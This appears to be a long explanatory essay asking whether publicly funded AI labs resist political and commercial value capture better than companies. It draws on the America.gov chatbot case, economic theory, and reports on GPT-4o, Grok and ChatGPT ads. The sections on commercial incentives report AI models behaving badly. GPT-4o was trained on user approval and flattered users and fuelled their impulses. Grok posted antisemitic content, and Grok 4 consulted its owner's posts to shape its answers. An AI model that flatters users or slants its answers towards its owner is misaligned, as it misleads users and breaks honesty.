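# Would publicly funded AI labs be more insulated from value capture than companies?

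## What is value capture, and what counts as a publicly funded lab?

*Policy 101*, a primer on public AI by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, points out that a handful of private companies develop most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People ask these models questions that have no neutral answer, and the company that develops a model decides what the model treats as settled and what it declines to discuss. Anyone with enough leverage over the company, such as an owner, a large customer or a regulator, can try to change those decisions. One proposed remedy is to build such models in government or university labs. Whether that would protect a model's values, or only change who applies the pressure, depends on how values get into a model and on who funds, owns and directs the lab.

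A case from autumn 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. On 29 September President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website where an AI chatbot answers questions about the US government. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led the work for the administration, with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Trump has falsely claimed for years that he won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that when users asked about it on launch day, the chatbot told them official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the replies started to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch, and that the chatbot began declining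 "political questions", including whether Trump had ever been impeached. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, the Axios reporter Avery Lotz (2026) describes asking that question the next morning and getting a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the electoral vote count. The plain answers had returned by the time Lotz's article appeared.

Nobody outside could tell why the chatbot's answers had changed. Fortune ran Weissert's story under a headline blaming the White House, but the story doesn't establish who made the change, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. By chance, a model may treat a borderline question as too political one time and not the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site stores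 some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that it could be chance, but thought the guardrails might also be biasing answers towards what the president or his party wants. The Straits Times noted that on 30 September the chatbot was still contradicting Trump's claims about inflation, which makes a thorough effort to remove unwelcome answers seem unlikely, though perhaps not a hurried one.

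### Where values enter a model

Developers build a model in stages, and people can alter its values at each of them.

It begins with the choice of training text. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of writing that the lab's data staff select and filter. Changing that selection for an existing model means training again, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to *Position*, a paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) that argues for public AI infrastructure. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of open-source models, classified its political leaning, and found a strong correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models. The correlation was already present in most base models, meaning models fresh from pre-training, and persisted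 through the later stages of training.

An outsider can influence this step without access to the lab. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models favour the government more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, so they also looked for state-coordinated media in open training corpora and ran pre-training experiments. A government that fills the web with its own text reaches every lab that collects text from the web. Neither public nor private ownership protects a lab against this, though careful filtering might.

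Developers then train the model towards chosen behaviour, a stage called post-training. Staff write example answers, or people rate the model's outputs and the training rewards the ones they prefer. Sometimes another AI model does the rating. Whoever writes the raters' instructions has a great deal of influence, and can use it in far less time than pre-training takes. Outsiders see very little of this stage. Even companies that release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) mostly keep their training data and post-training methods private, so researchers can observe the outputs but cannot fully establish the reasons for them, as Tan and colleagues complain.

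Many developers also write a model specification, which states how the model should behave and what it should value. A few senior people can rewrite it in an afternoon, but the model does not change until someone trains or instructs it to follow the new version. If the developer publishes the specification, this is the easiest step to monitor, since anyone can compare versions. But a published specification is evidence only of what the developer intends. A lab under pressure could leave the text unchanged and quietly change the instructions it gives its raters.

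The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, is quicker to change. Whoever operates the product can edit it in minutes without retraining the model, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Grok more than once in 2025. The operator may not be the lab, since a government department that rents a model usually writes its own system prompt. Outsiders may notice a change in the model's answers within the hour if they happen to ask the right question, but they cannot read the prompt unless the operator publishes it. When Axios asked about America.gov's guardrails, the General Services Administration did not immediately respond, and the chatbot refused to disclose its instructions.

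Usage rules come last and cover who may use the model and for what, the filters that enforce this, and which model handles a request. An operator can change them overnight. The written terms are usually public, but the filters are not. Tan and colleagues add that outside testers often cannot confirm which version of a model they are testing or whether it matches the public version, so even a careful before-and-after comparison can mislead.

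Faster ways of changing a model's answers are therefore harder to conceal. An official who wanted to fix an embarrassing answer the same day would change the system prompt, and people would probably notice. Someone who wanted influence for years would do better to change the training text or the raters' instructions, which is slower but hard to detect and hard to reverse.

### Capture, steering and the disputed line between them

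Value capture happens when a party with leverage over a lab changes the values the lab's models express to serve that party's own ends, against the interests of users or the public. The phrase has two other uses. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses it to mean that a person or group adopts a value from outside without adapting it, as when holidaymakers skip the opera because it would not add to their Fitbit step counts. *Value Capture Theory* (Gans and Ryall, 2017) reviews the phrase's use in business strategy, where it concerns how much a firm keeps of the economic value it helps to create.

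Steering is broader than capture. It covers any deliberate attempt, legitimate or not, by a funder, owner or government to change what a lab or research body does or says. A parliament that bars a public model from explaining how to make nerve gas is steering it, and so is a health ministry that wants its chatbot to follow the national vaccination schedule. Hardly anyone would call either one capture. Supporters of public AI want some steering; Schneier and colleagues ask for political oversight and public participation "through democratic processes".

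Whether steering counts as capture depends mostly on who benefits and whether the party giving the instruction would accept the same rule with its rivals in office. If the administration had announced in advance that America.gov would stay out of party politics, whoever was president, that would be a defensible rule for a government service, but an order to drop the 2020 election result because the president disputes it would not be. Users could see the same refusal in either case, so outputs alone rarely show whether capture has occurred.

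People also disagree, sometimes in bad faith, about which side of the line a case falls on. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post printed the prompt in full. In the press release *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey's office framed this as a matter of honest advertising, arguing that since the companies present their chatbots as neutral, the state may ask whether they trained them to distort history. Critics saw an attempt to outlaw criticism of Trump, as the title of Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* shows. The same article recalls that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had investigated the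 kind of government pressure that Bailey, also a Republican, was now applying. Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

Bailey's complaint looks much more like attempted capture than consumer protection, because it was about one president's place in a ranking on antisemitism, which is a matter of opinion. Bailey would certainly reject that description, and consumer protection is a proper job for an attorney general, who can fairly question a company that advertises neutrality. It is generally safer to count instances of steering, which leave a record in letters, orders and budgets, and then argue case by case about whether they amount to capture.

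### The range of labs

A public lab depends mainly on public money. This definition covers many arrangements, because governments can fund research in many ways without running it themselves. They also have some ways to influence companies they don't fund. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of lab, though individual labs vary.

| Kind of lab | Who mostly pays | Who owns it | Who can replace its head |
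|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Investors and customers | Shareholders | The board, or a controlling founder |
| Company with a state shareholder | Investors, customers and the state | Shareholders, including the state | The board, with the state voting |
| University lab on grants | Research funders, often public ones | The university | The university |
| Government department | Taxpayers, through the annual budget | The state | A minister or president |
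| Contractor-run national lab | Taxpayers, through a contract | The state owns the site, a contractor employs the staff | The contractor, often with the department's consent |
| Statutory independent body | Taxpayers, or a levy fixed by law | The state, or the body itself | Whoever the statute names, often only for stated reasons |
| Intergovernmental body | Member states | The members jointly | A council of the members |

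Only the last five can be public labs, and a university lab counts as one only if its grants come mainly from public funders. Oak Ridge in Tennessee is a contractor-run national lab, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an intergovernmental body.

Different people often hold a lab's funding, ownership and control. The funder pays the bills, the owner holds title to the computers and the trained model, and whoever has control decides what the lab does from day to day. At a university, a ministry may pay, while the university owns the equipment and a professor chooses the research. On America.gov, the administration controls the service while companies supply the models. Steering a lab requires control or a way of getting it. Funders and owners can often get it by threatening next year's budget or voting out a board, but how easily they can do so varies enormously between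 kinds of lab.

Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, make a similar separation. They list public control, public funding and public production as distinct things, and hold that infrastructure can be public without belonging to the state so long as the public governs or oversees it. They then place AI projects on a "gradient of publicness", according to how open a project is, how far it serves public goals and how much control the public has over it. The gradient has six levels:

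1. Components that companies share, such as PyTorch, the programming library that Meta released.
2. Commercial platforms with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face, where developers exchange models and datasets.
3. Public computing, such as the European Union's AI Factories, which run on a mix of public and private money.
4. Components made as public goods, such as Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech.
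5. Complete open systems that rely on commercial computing, such as OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on Google's machines.
6. Complete systems on public computing, such as Alia, a model for Spanish and Spain's co-official languages that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on its own supercomputer.

The gradient is useful for judging independence from companies, as its designers intended, but much less so for judging independence from governments. No cloud provider can pressure Alia by withdrawing its computers, because a public institution supplies the staff and machines, but whoever sets that institution's budget has power over both. A project that moves up the gradient may therefore escape commercial pressure but become subject to political pressure. Sieker and colleagues report a warning from the Mozilla Foundation that public AI could come to depend too heavily on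 governments and their money. They reply that Mozilla has no concrete plan for the dependencies that already exist, which is fair but does not resolve the concern. The gradient also ranks projects from non-profits such as Mozilla and the Allen Institute highly, so a high rank does not make a project a public lab.

### Channels of pressure and measures of insulation

Comparing labs needs a yardstick that works for ministries and companies alike. Pressure reaches a lab through five channels:

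- Money: budgets, grants, investments and contracts, which the payer can cut, delay or attach conditions to.
- Appointments: the power to choose and dismiss the people in charge.
- Orders and rules: laws, regulations, legal threats and direct instructions from a superior. Bailey's letters belong here, although the companies that received them are private.
- Control of publication: a say over which findings, documents or models the lab may release.
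- The market: customers, advertisers and investors, who can take their business elsewhere.

In a government department, one minister may hold the first four of these channels at once. The market influences a company most, but its regulators and government customers also have channels for influencing it.

Insulation is how hard it is for an outside party to steer a lab, and it has four measures. The first is the number of channels open to that party. A lab with ten equal funders may be better insulated than a lab with one, even on the same total budget, because each funder can threaten to withdraw less money. The second is the burden on the party making the attempt, which includes lost votes, court cases and embarrassment as well as expense. The third is visibility, meaning whether outsiders would notice the attempt and could trace it to someone. The fourth is how easily the lab or its successors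 could undo the change.

Suppose an official did order the change on America.gov. The official would have needed only one channel, a direct instruction, with no vote, new contract or retraining. Journalists saw the effect the same day but could not trace it to anyone, and reversing the change took about a day. To make Gemini refuse the question for all of Google's users, the same official would have needed a contract or a legal threat to get Google to agree. Both take more effort than an instruction and tend to leave a written record.

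The four measures do not add up to a single score. An easy change that everyone can see and reverse may do less harm than a difficult one hidden in the training data. Insulation also makes legitimate steering harder. If a president cannot force a lab to change its model, a parliament will also struggle to correct the model when the lab's own staff have put their politics into it.

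## Why might public money protect a model's values, and why might it not?

Supporters of public labs think a model ends up serving whoever pays for it, so the public should pay. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made this case early on in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security. He predicted that using AI in the late 2020s would be like having a butler who hears every conversation and secretly works for a corporation. Critics of public labs largely agree that a model serves its funder, but they fear governments more than corporations. They expect presidents and ministers to use a model their government funds just as shareholders would use a company's.

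Economists have studied much the same problem in newspapers, courts and prisons. Their theories show what each side has to assume, but they don't settle the argument.

### The case for public labs

A tax-funded lab has no shareholders to satisfy and doesn't need to sell advertising. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) imagine public models that never take an advertiser's money to promote a brand. They recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect the public from unrestrained corporate AI, and argue that the market turned both labs into the kind of company their founders had feared. In an early essay, Schneier is nearly as doubtful about non-profits as about companies, because donors may be fickle and leaders change.

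Even without a profit motive, someone has to choose the training text and write the raters' instructions. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, want a federal agency to make those choices, with political oversight and public participation. They suggest one about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023.

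Some companies have consulted the public. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues that a company can ignore the advice, while public AI has an "enforceable form of democratic input built in". The paper adds that the quality of this input depends on how the country is governed and on whether the lab holds hearings, takes a vote or just learns from citizens' use of the model. Enforceable input is probably the best argument for public labs, but depending on the law, the power to enforce it may belong to a minister.

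Vincent and colleagues also expect public labs to be easier to inspect than companies, since a public lab could let researchers study the inside of the model. But the lab might choose not to, and Vincent and colleagues concede that public bodies may fall short on transparency. America.gov's chatbot refused to disclose its instructions, so a government service can be as secretive as a company.

Another argument for public labs is that they would give the government skilled staff. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from Vanderbilt University, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government run its own versions of some layers of the AI industry (hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications) alongside private ones, and regulate the private ones like utilities. They blame decades of contracting-out for expensive work of uneven quality and a loss of skill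 inside government. Officials who had built a model themselves could judge a company's model much better, so on this view a public lab would help protect the values of private models as well as its own.

Supporters disagree about how much the government should take over. Most want a "public option", a government model that competes with private ones. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein proposed a publicly controlled frontier model on 31 May 2026, along with subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, according to an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). That June, Schneier and Sanders also backed a public option in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They preferred it to state shareholdings, which would give the government a reason to favour the companies it part-owned. Their example was Apertus, which Swiss public researchers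 trained on public supercomputers. They admitted it doesn't seriously compete with the best company models on performance, but hoped its openness would pressure companies to behave better. By August they were arguing that the United States should turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national labs if investors abandoned them.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crash. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), says the owners should get nothing for their companies and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman also worries that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. But seizing the companies under that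 law would put their models directly under the president, who heads the security state. This would make political steering easier, regardless of its effect on the oligarchs.

### The case against

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied to Klein in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The designers of a public model would have to decide which sources to trust, which values to build in and how to balance them, and Nighohossian expects those decisions to depend on who is in power. One administration might give more weight to the Wall Street Journal, and the next to the New York Times. Nighohossian adds that the first year of Trump's second term showed how far a president can influence the whole government, and sees no reason an AI lab would be an exception.

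Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute objects to state control in any form, from outright ownership to partnerships. Thierer argues that officials would pick winners and companies would compete to please officials instead of customers. In Thierer's view, once the government has a stake, decisions about a model's design and acceptable outputs become political, and unpopular groups or ideas become easier to penalise. Thierer also quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself".

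These warnings are much stronger against a monopoly than against a public option. If a government model stood alongside five private ones, a user who distrusted it could use another. One of Thierer's main examples is also awkward for his argument because it involves private companies. He says Brendan Carr, the chairman of the federal communications regulator, threatened private broadcasters' licences because of their coverage of the Iran war. This shows that officials use whatever power they have over the media, but it gives no reason to think that private ownership takes that power away.

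Sanders and colleagues, who support public AI, also saw this danger. They wrote in 2024 that "shifting political winds" would surround a public AI agency, and that nobody can uproot an essential technology every four to eight years. They argued that the administration of public AI "can and must be different", but they left Nighohossian's objection unanswered because they proposed no fixed terms, protected budget or other rule to make it so.

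Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) also objects, from the left, that AI is a weapon employers use to cheapen labour and that nationalising it would not change that. This seems too strong, since a lab with different customers could build different things. But a government that wanted AI mainly to save on salaries would give its lab much the same purpose as a private employer would.

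### The price of silencing every lab

A theory about the press can make the critics' fear more precise. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) works out when a politician can buy the silence of every news outlet in a country.

Suppose *n* outlets all have proof that the politician in office is bad. The politician can privately offer each one a favour for dropping the story, such as cash or a policy that helps the owner's other businesses. Because of legal limits and the risk of prosecution, the politician must spend τ for every unit of benefit that reaches an outlet. An outlet that publishes alone earns *a* from its audience, and if several publish, they share that amount. If the story stays quiet, the politician stays in office, which is worth *r* to them.

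It might seem enough to pay each outlet its share of the lost audience, *a*/*n*. But each outlet knows that if the others stay silent, it can publish alone and earn the full *a*. It will accept nothing less, so the politician has to pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the story. Silence is worth buying only if

*n* × τ × *a* ≤ *r*.

Records from Peru in the 1990s suggest how expensive this can be. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept careful accounts of bribes. Besley and Prat cite research showing that media outlets received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians.

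In the AI version of the condition, the outlets are labs and the story is an answer that a politician wants models to stop giving. The table uses invented numbers, with *r* = 10 and *a* = 1.

| Arrangement | Cost of silencing every lab | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five private labs, τ = 3 | 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 | Too expensive, so the labs stay free |
| Three private labs, τ = 3 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | The politician silences them |
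| One public lab, τ = 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | The politician silences it |
| One well-protected public lab, τ = 12 | 1 × 12 × 1 = 12 | Too expensive, so the lab stays free |
| Five private labs (τ = 3) and one public lab (τ = 1) | 15 + 1 = 16 | Too expensive, so not all fall silent |

Replacing five companies with one public lab cuts the politician's cost from 15 to 1, while adding a public lab alongside them raises it to 16. Under this theory, a public option and nationalisation are therefore nearly opposite policies, although the same people sometimes propose both. The theory also counts against Schneier and Sanders's August plan, unless the companies would otherwise disappear, since the number of labs would then fall anyway.

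The low τ for a public lab is an assumption. Besley and Prat expect favours to reach state-owned media most easily, but make an exception for organisations whose governance guarantees real independence, such as the BBC. A lab with such protection would belong in the fourth row. They did find that countries with more state-owned newspapers tend to have longer-serving leaders and more corruption, but warn against reading this as cause and effect.

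Not all companies have a high τ either. Besley and Prat think private media with many shareholders are the hardest to influence, and outlets belonging to larger groups are easier. Until 2003, the carmaker Fiat's group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a government could please the group by restricting car imports from Asia. Google and SpaceX also have large businesses outside AI that a government can help or hurt, so their labs may be easier to influence than a lab that sells only AI.

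In an extension of the theory, high start-up costs make capture easier because fewer outlets enter the market. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so Klein's subsidised computing might protect values better than Klein's public model would, provided it helped new labs start and officials could not withdraw it from labs they disliked.

All of this assumes that the politician must deal with each lab separately, but a law can bind every lab at once. If passing one takes 8 in effort and lost votes, and silence is worth 10 to the politician, the law is worth passing whether there are five labs or fifty. Having many labs therefore gives no protection against such a law. R Street's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* counts more than 1,200 AI bills in the United States in 2025, of which 145 became law, and objects that some legislation presses developers to train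 models towards the government's idea of fairness. A law is at least public, and a court can strike it down or a later parliament can repeal it.

### Where labs differ from newspapers

Besley and Prat assume that if one outlet publishes the story, every voter learns of it. That is reasonable for a scandal, because once one outlet has reported it, the silence of the others hardly matters. An honest AI model doesn't inform the users of a steered one in the same way. Someone who asks a steered model about an election gets a slanted answer, even if four other models would have answered correctly.

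The politician then doesn't need to steer every lab. Suppose that the benefit of steering a lab depends on its share of users, with all users together worth 10. Steering one of five equal private labs is worth 2 but costs 3, so the politician leaves them alone. If one company has half the users, steering it is worth 5, which exceeds the cost, so the politician does it. Steering a public lab with a fifth of the users is worth 2 but costs only 1, so the politician steers that lab too. A public option could therefore make the whole industry harder to steer and still be the first lab to give in.

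Newspapers also earn money from a scoop, so silencing them is expensive. For that reason, Besley and Prat regard a more commercial press as a safeguard. Commercial revenue protects AI labs in the same way only if users notice and reward honest answers. If users can't detect a slant, a lab loses very little by adding one. Reducing *a* from 1 to 0.1 cuts the cost of silencing all five private labs from 15 to 1.5. Rival models still help if journalists or researchers compare their answers and expose the one that differs.

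Some readers may prefer slanted news. Besley and Prat cite research in which outlets please readers by confirming what they already believe. When outlets do this, more competition can increase bias.

The theory's biggest gap is that it includes only one party trying to buy silence, the politician in office. If that party is an advertiser or a wealthy investor instead, the result can reverse. For an advertiser, τ would be very high at a public lab that the law forbids to take outside money, and low at a company that sells advertising. The condition implies that a lab is easiest to steer for those who already have a way of rewarding it, which for a public lab mostly means politicians. It doesn't establish which kind of lab is safer in general.

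### Which decisions voters should control

Sanders and colleagues want political oversight of a public lab's design decisions, and the usual justification is that officials should answer to voters. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when answering to voters improves decisions. They compare decisions made directly by voters, by a "politician" who faces re-election, and by a "judge", meaning any official whose decisions don't affect their tenure. The head of a well-protected lab would count as a judge.

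There are two periods, with one decision in each. Voters think one option is better, and they are right with probability *p*. The official knows which option is better for the public, but shares the public's preferences only with probability π. Each good decision is worth 1 to voters.

On a technical question with *p* = 0.6 and π = 0.8, voters deciding for themselves can expect 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total. A judge follows their own preference in both periods, which gives 1.6. A politician who badly wants to keep the job chooses whatever is popular in the first period and follows their own preference in the second, when there is no further election to win, which gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. In the first period the politician knew the right answer and ignored it, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

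If the question is familiar and *p* rises to 0.9, voters do best by deciding for themselves, with 1.8 against the judge's 1.6. Elections can also work well when politicians care more about the decision than the job, because such politicians don't pander and voters can replace one whose choices look suspicious. With the first set of numbers, this gives about 1.63, slightly better than the judge. Pandering is also less of a risk if voters are likely to find out before the election whether the decision was right.

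Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges should make highly technical decisions, partly because a politician who may lose office for acting on expert advice has less reason to seek it. They consider voters familiar with matters of basic values, which favours public control. But they prefer judges when a majority is likely to mistreat a minority.

For a public lab, this suggests dividing up the work. Elected representatives could set broad principles, such as how far a model should respect an adult's risky choices. Protected staff would then decide how to filter the training text, how certain the model should sound about a drug's side effects, and how it should describe an unpopular religion. This division would be hard to maintain in post-training, because the instructions given to raters often contain both technical and value judgments. Sanders and colleagues' plan would expose too much of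 the lab's work to politics, because it puts design decisions in general under political oversight.

The theory gives even less support to letting a president dismiss the lab's head at will. Maskin and Tirole study officials who answer to voters and leave out those who answer to a superior, because including them would require a theory of what the superior wants. A lab head who could be dismissed this way would pander to the president, who may want something the public doesn't. Accountability to the public can also backfire. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson review cases in which making officials answer to poorly informed citizens leads to worse behaviour, because those citizens reward bad decisions. But protecting officials from dismissal has a drawback too, since a judge in Maskin and Tirole's model who doesn't share the public's values keeps the job for both periods.

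### What a contract leaves out

A government that doesn't want to run a lab could pay a company to supply a model. Schneier rejects this in his early essay because buying a private model would give the public no detailed insight into how the company trained it. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) explain why such a gap matters in *The Proper Scope of Government*, using private prisons as their main example. A contract can specify the number of beds, but not every situation in which a guard should or should not use force.

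In this theory, whoever runs a service can look for ways to improve it and ways to make it cheaper. A private owner can make any saving the contract doesn't forbid and keep the money, but has to negotiate a higher price with the government to profit from an improvement. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change and receives only part of the benefit. The private owner therefore puts more effort into both, and too much into saving money.

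Suppose a lab could save 5 by dropping a round of checks on its training text, the drop in quality would cost users 4, and working out how to do it would take effort worth 2. Society would lose 1 overall. A private owner would gain 5 − 2 = 3 and drop the checks. A public manager would receive at most a share of the net benefit of 5 − 4 = 1, which doesn't cover the effort, and so would keep them.

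A contract for an AI model can specify its price, speed and test scores, but it is much harder to specify that the model should not flatter users or should treat disputed questions fairly. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny would predict that a company under contract cuts corners on these qualities, even if nobody is trying to steer it. They would also predict slower improvement at a public lab, which matters because careful values do little good in a model that hardly anyone uses. Nighohossian thinks a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, and Vincent and colleagues accept that a public model that can't compete risks irrelevance.

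Hart, Shleifer and Vishny favour public provision where hidden cost-cutting does serious harm and innovation matters little. They favour private provision where innovation matters a lot, where competition or a good contract can control cost-cutting, or where politicians use public jobs as rewards. Frontier AI has features from both lists, so a government might do best to run the parts where carelessness is hardest to detect, such as checking training text and testing finished models, and leave the rest to companies. But this assumes, as their basic theory does, that the government wants good quality for the public, and an official who wanted a slanted model would have no reason to refuse a change that slanted it.

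## How do commercial incentives shape the values of company models?

A company can distort its model's values even if no one orders it to. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny expect a contractor to neglect whatever the contract leaves out. A company has a similar reason to neglect what it can't easily measure, and it can count users, clicks and approving ratings much more easily than honest answers. Owners and advertisers can also apply more deliberate pressure.

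### Training on approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem arose in post-training, where OpenAI uses several reward signals to score whether the model's answers are correct, safe, in line with the company's model specification, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

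Giving approval more weight in a model's reward can train it to flatter, even if nobody has asked for flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the reward and approval for 10%, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

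OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and none of those required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. Two days after completing the release, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

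OpenAI then promised to test for flattery before each release, to let poor behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done this time.

This wasn't value capture in the strict sense, since no one set out to change the model's values for their own benefit. OpenAI's specification discourages flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue, but a company that earns its money from subscriptions and usage has an obvious reason to trust a trial in which users like the product. Any lab that trained on approval could make the same mistake.

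### Owners

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, and answers questions on his social network X. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that users found in February 2025 that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, said Musk was not involved, and reversed the change. The instruction is hard to defend as a neutral rule, whoever wrote it, because it protected two named people.

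In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had promoted. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and admitted that someone had got round its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It didn't name the person, but it started publishing its prompts and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

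Musk's own wishes are easier to trace in the July episode. In June, Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the second instruction that day.

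xAI gave a slightly different explanation in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blaming outdated instructions that a code change had reintroduced for 16 hours. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", while others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and "keep it engaging". If this is right, an owner's politics and a wish for engagement combined to produce the worst answers.

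In a more controlled test, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper's report as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test is good evidence that xAI's edits changed Grok's politics, but also that editing a system prompt is an imprecise way to do this.

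Grok 4, which xAI released that month, showed that an owner's views may shape a model's answers without any instruction from the owner. When asked which side it supported between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts before answering, although its system prompt did not tell it to. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that it used Musk's views as a guide because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company told the model to rely on its own analysis and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

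Companies can also influence a model in ways that are less visible than its system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok still avoided its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed since it removed the February instruction. The article suggests that further training or some adjustment of the outputs may be the reason. An ordinary model update could also explain it, and outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

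### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that 20,000 advertisers had run campaigns by late August, and OpenAI said in October that over 100,000 had done so.

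The advertisements appear on the free and cheapest paid plans. The system matches them to the subject of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October a specially built language model was working out what the user wanted over several messages, running auctions among advertisers and placing the resulting advertisements. That month OpenAI also introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

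OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertising doesn't change the answers. OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them visually separate, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. When the test began, OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Excluding those topics probably protects values more than the labels do, since OpenAI earns nothing directly from advertisers however a political conversation goes.

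The promise is clearer about advertisers who want to buy a better answer than about what OpenAI might do for its own reasons. Most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as sales, so the company earns more when conversations lead people to buy things. Without any advertiser asking, it could train ChatGPT to steer conversations towards shopping in general, favouring no brand. Nothing in OpenAI's statements suggests it has done so, but it plans "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, which may make the separation harder to maintain.

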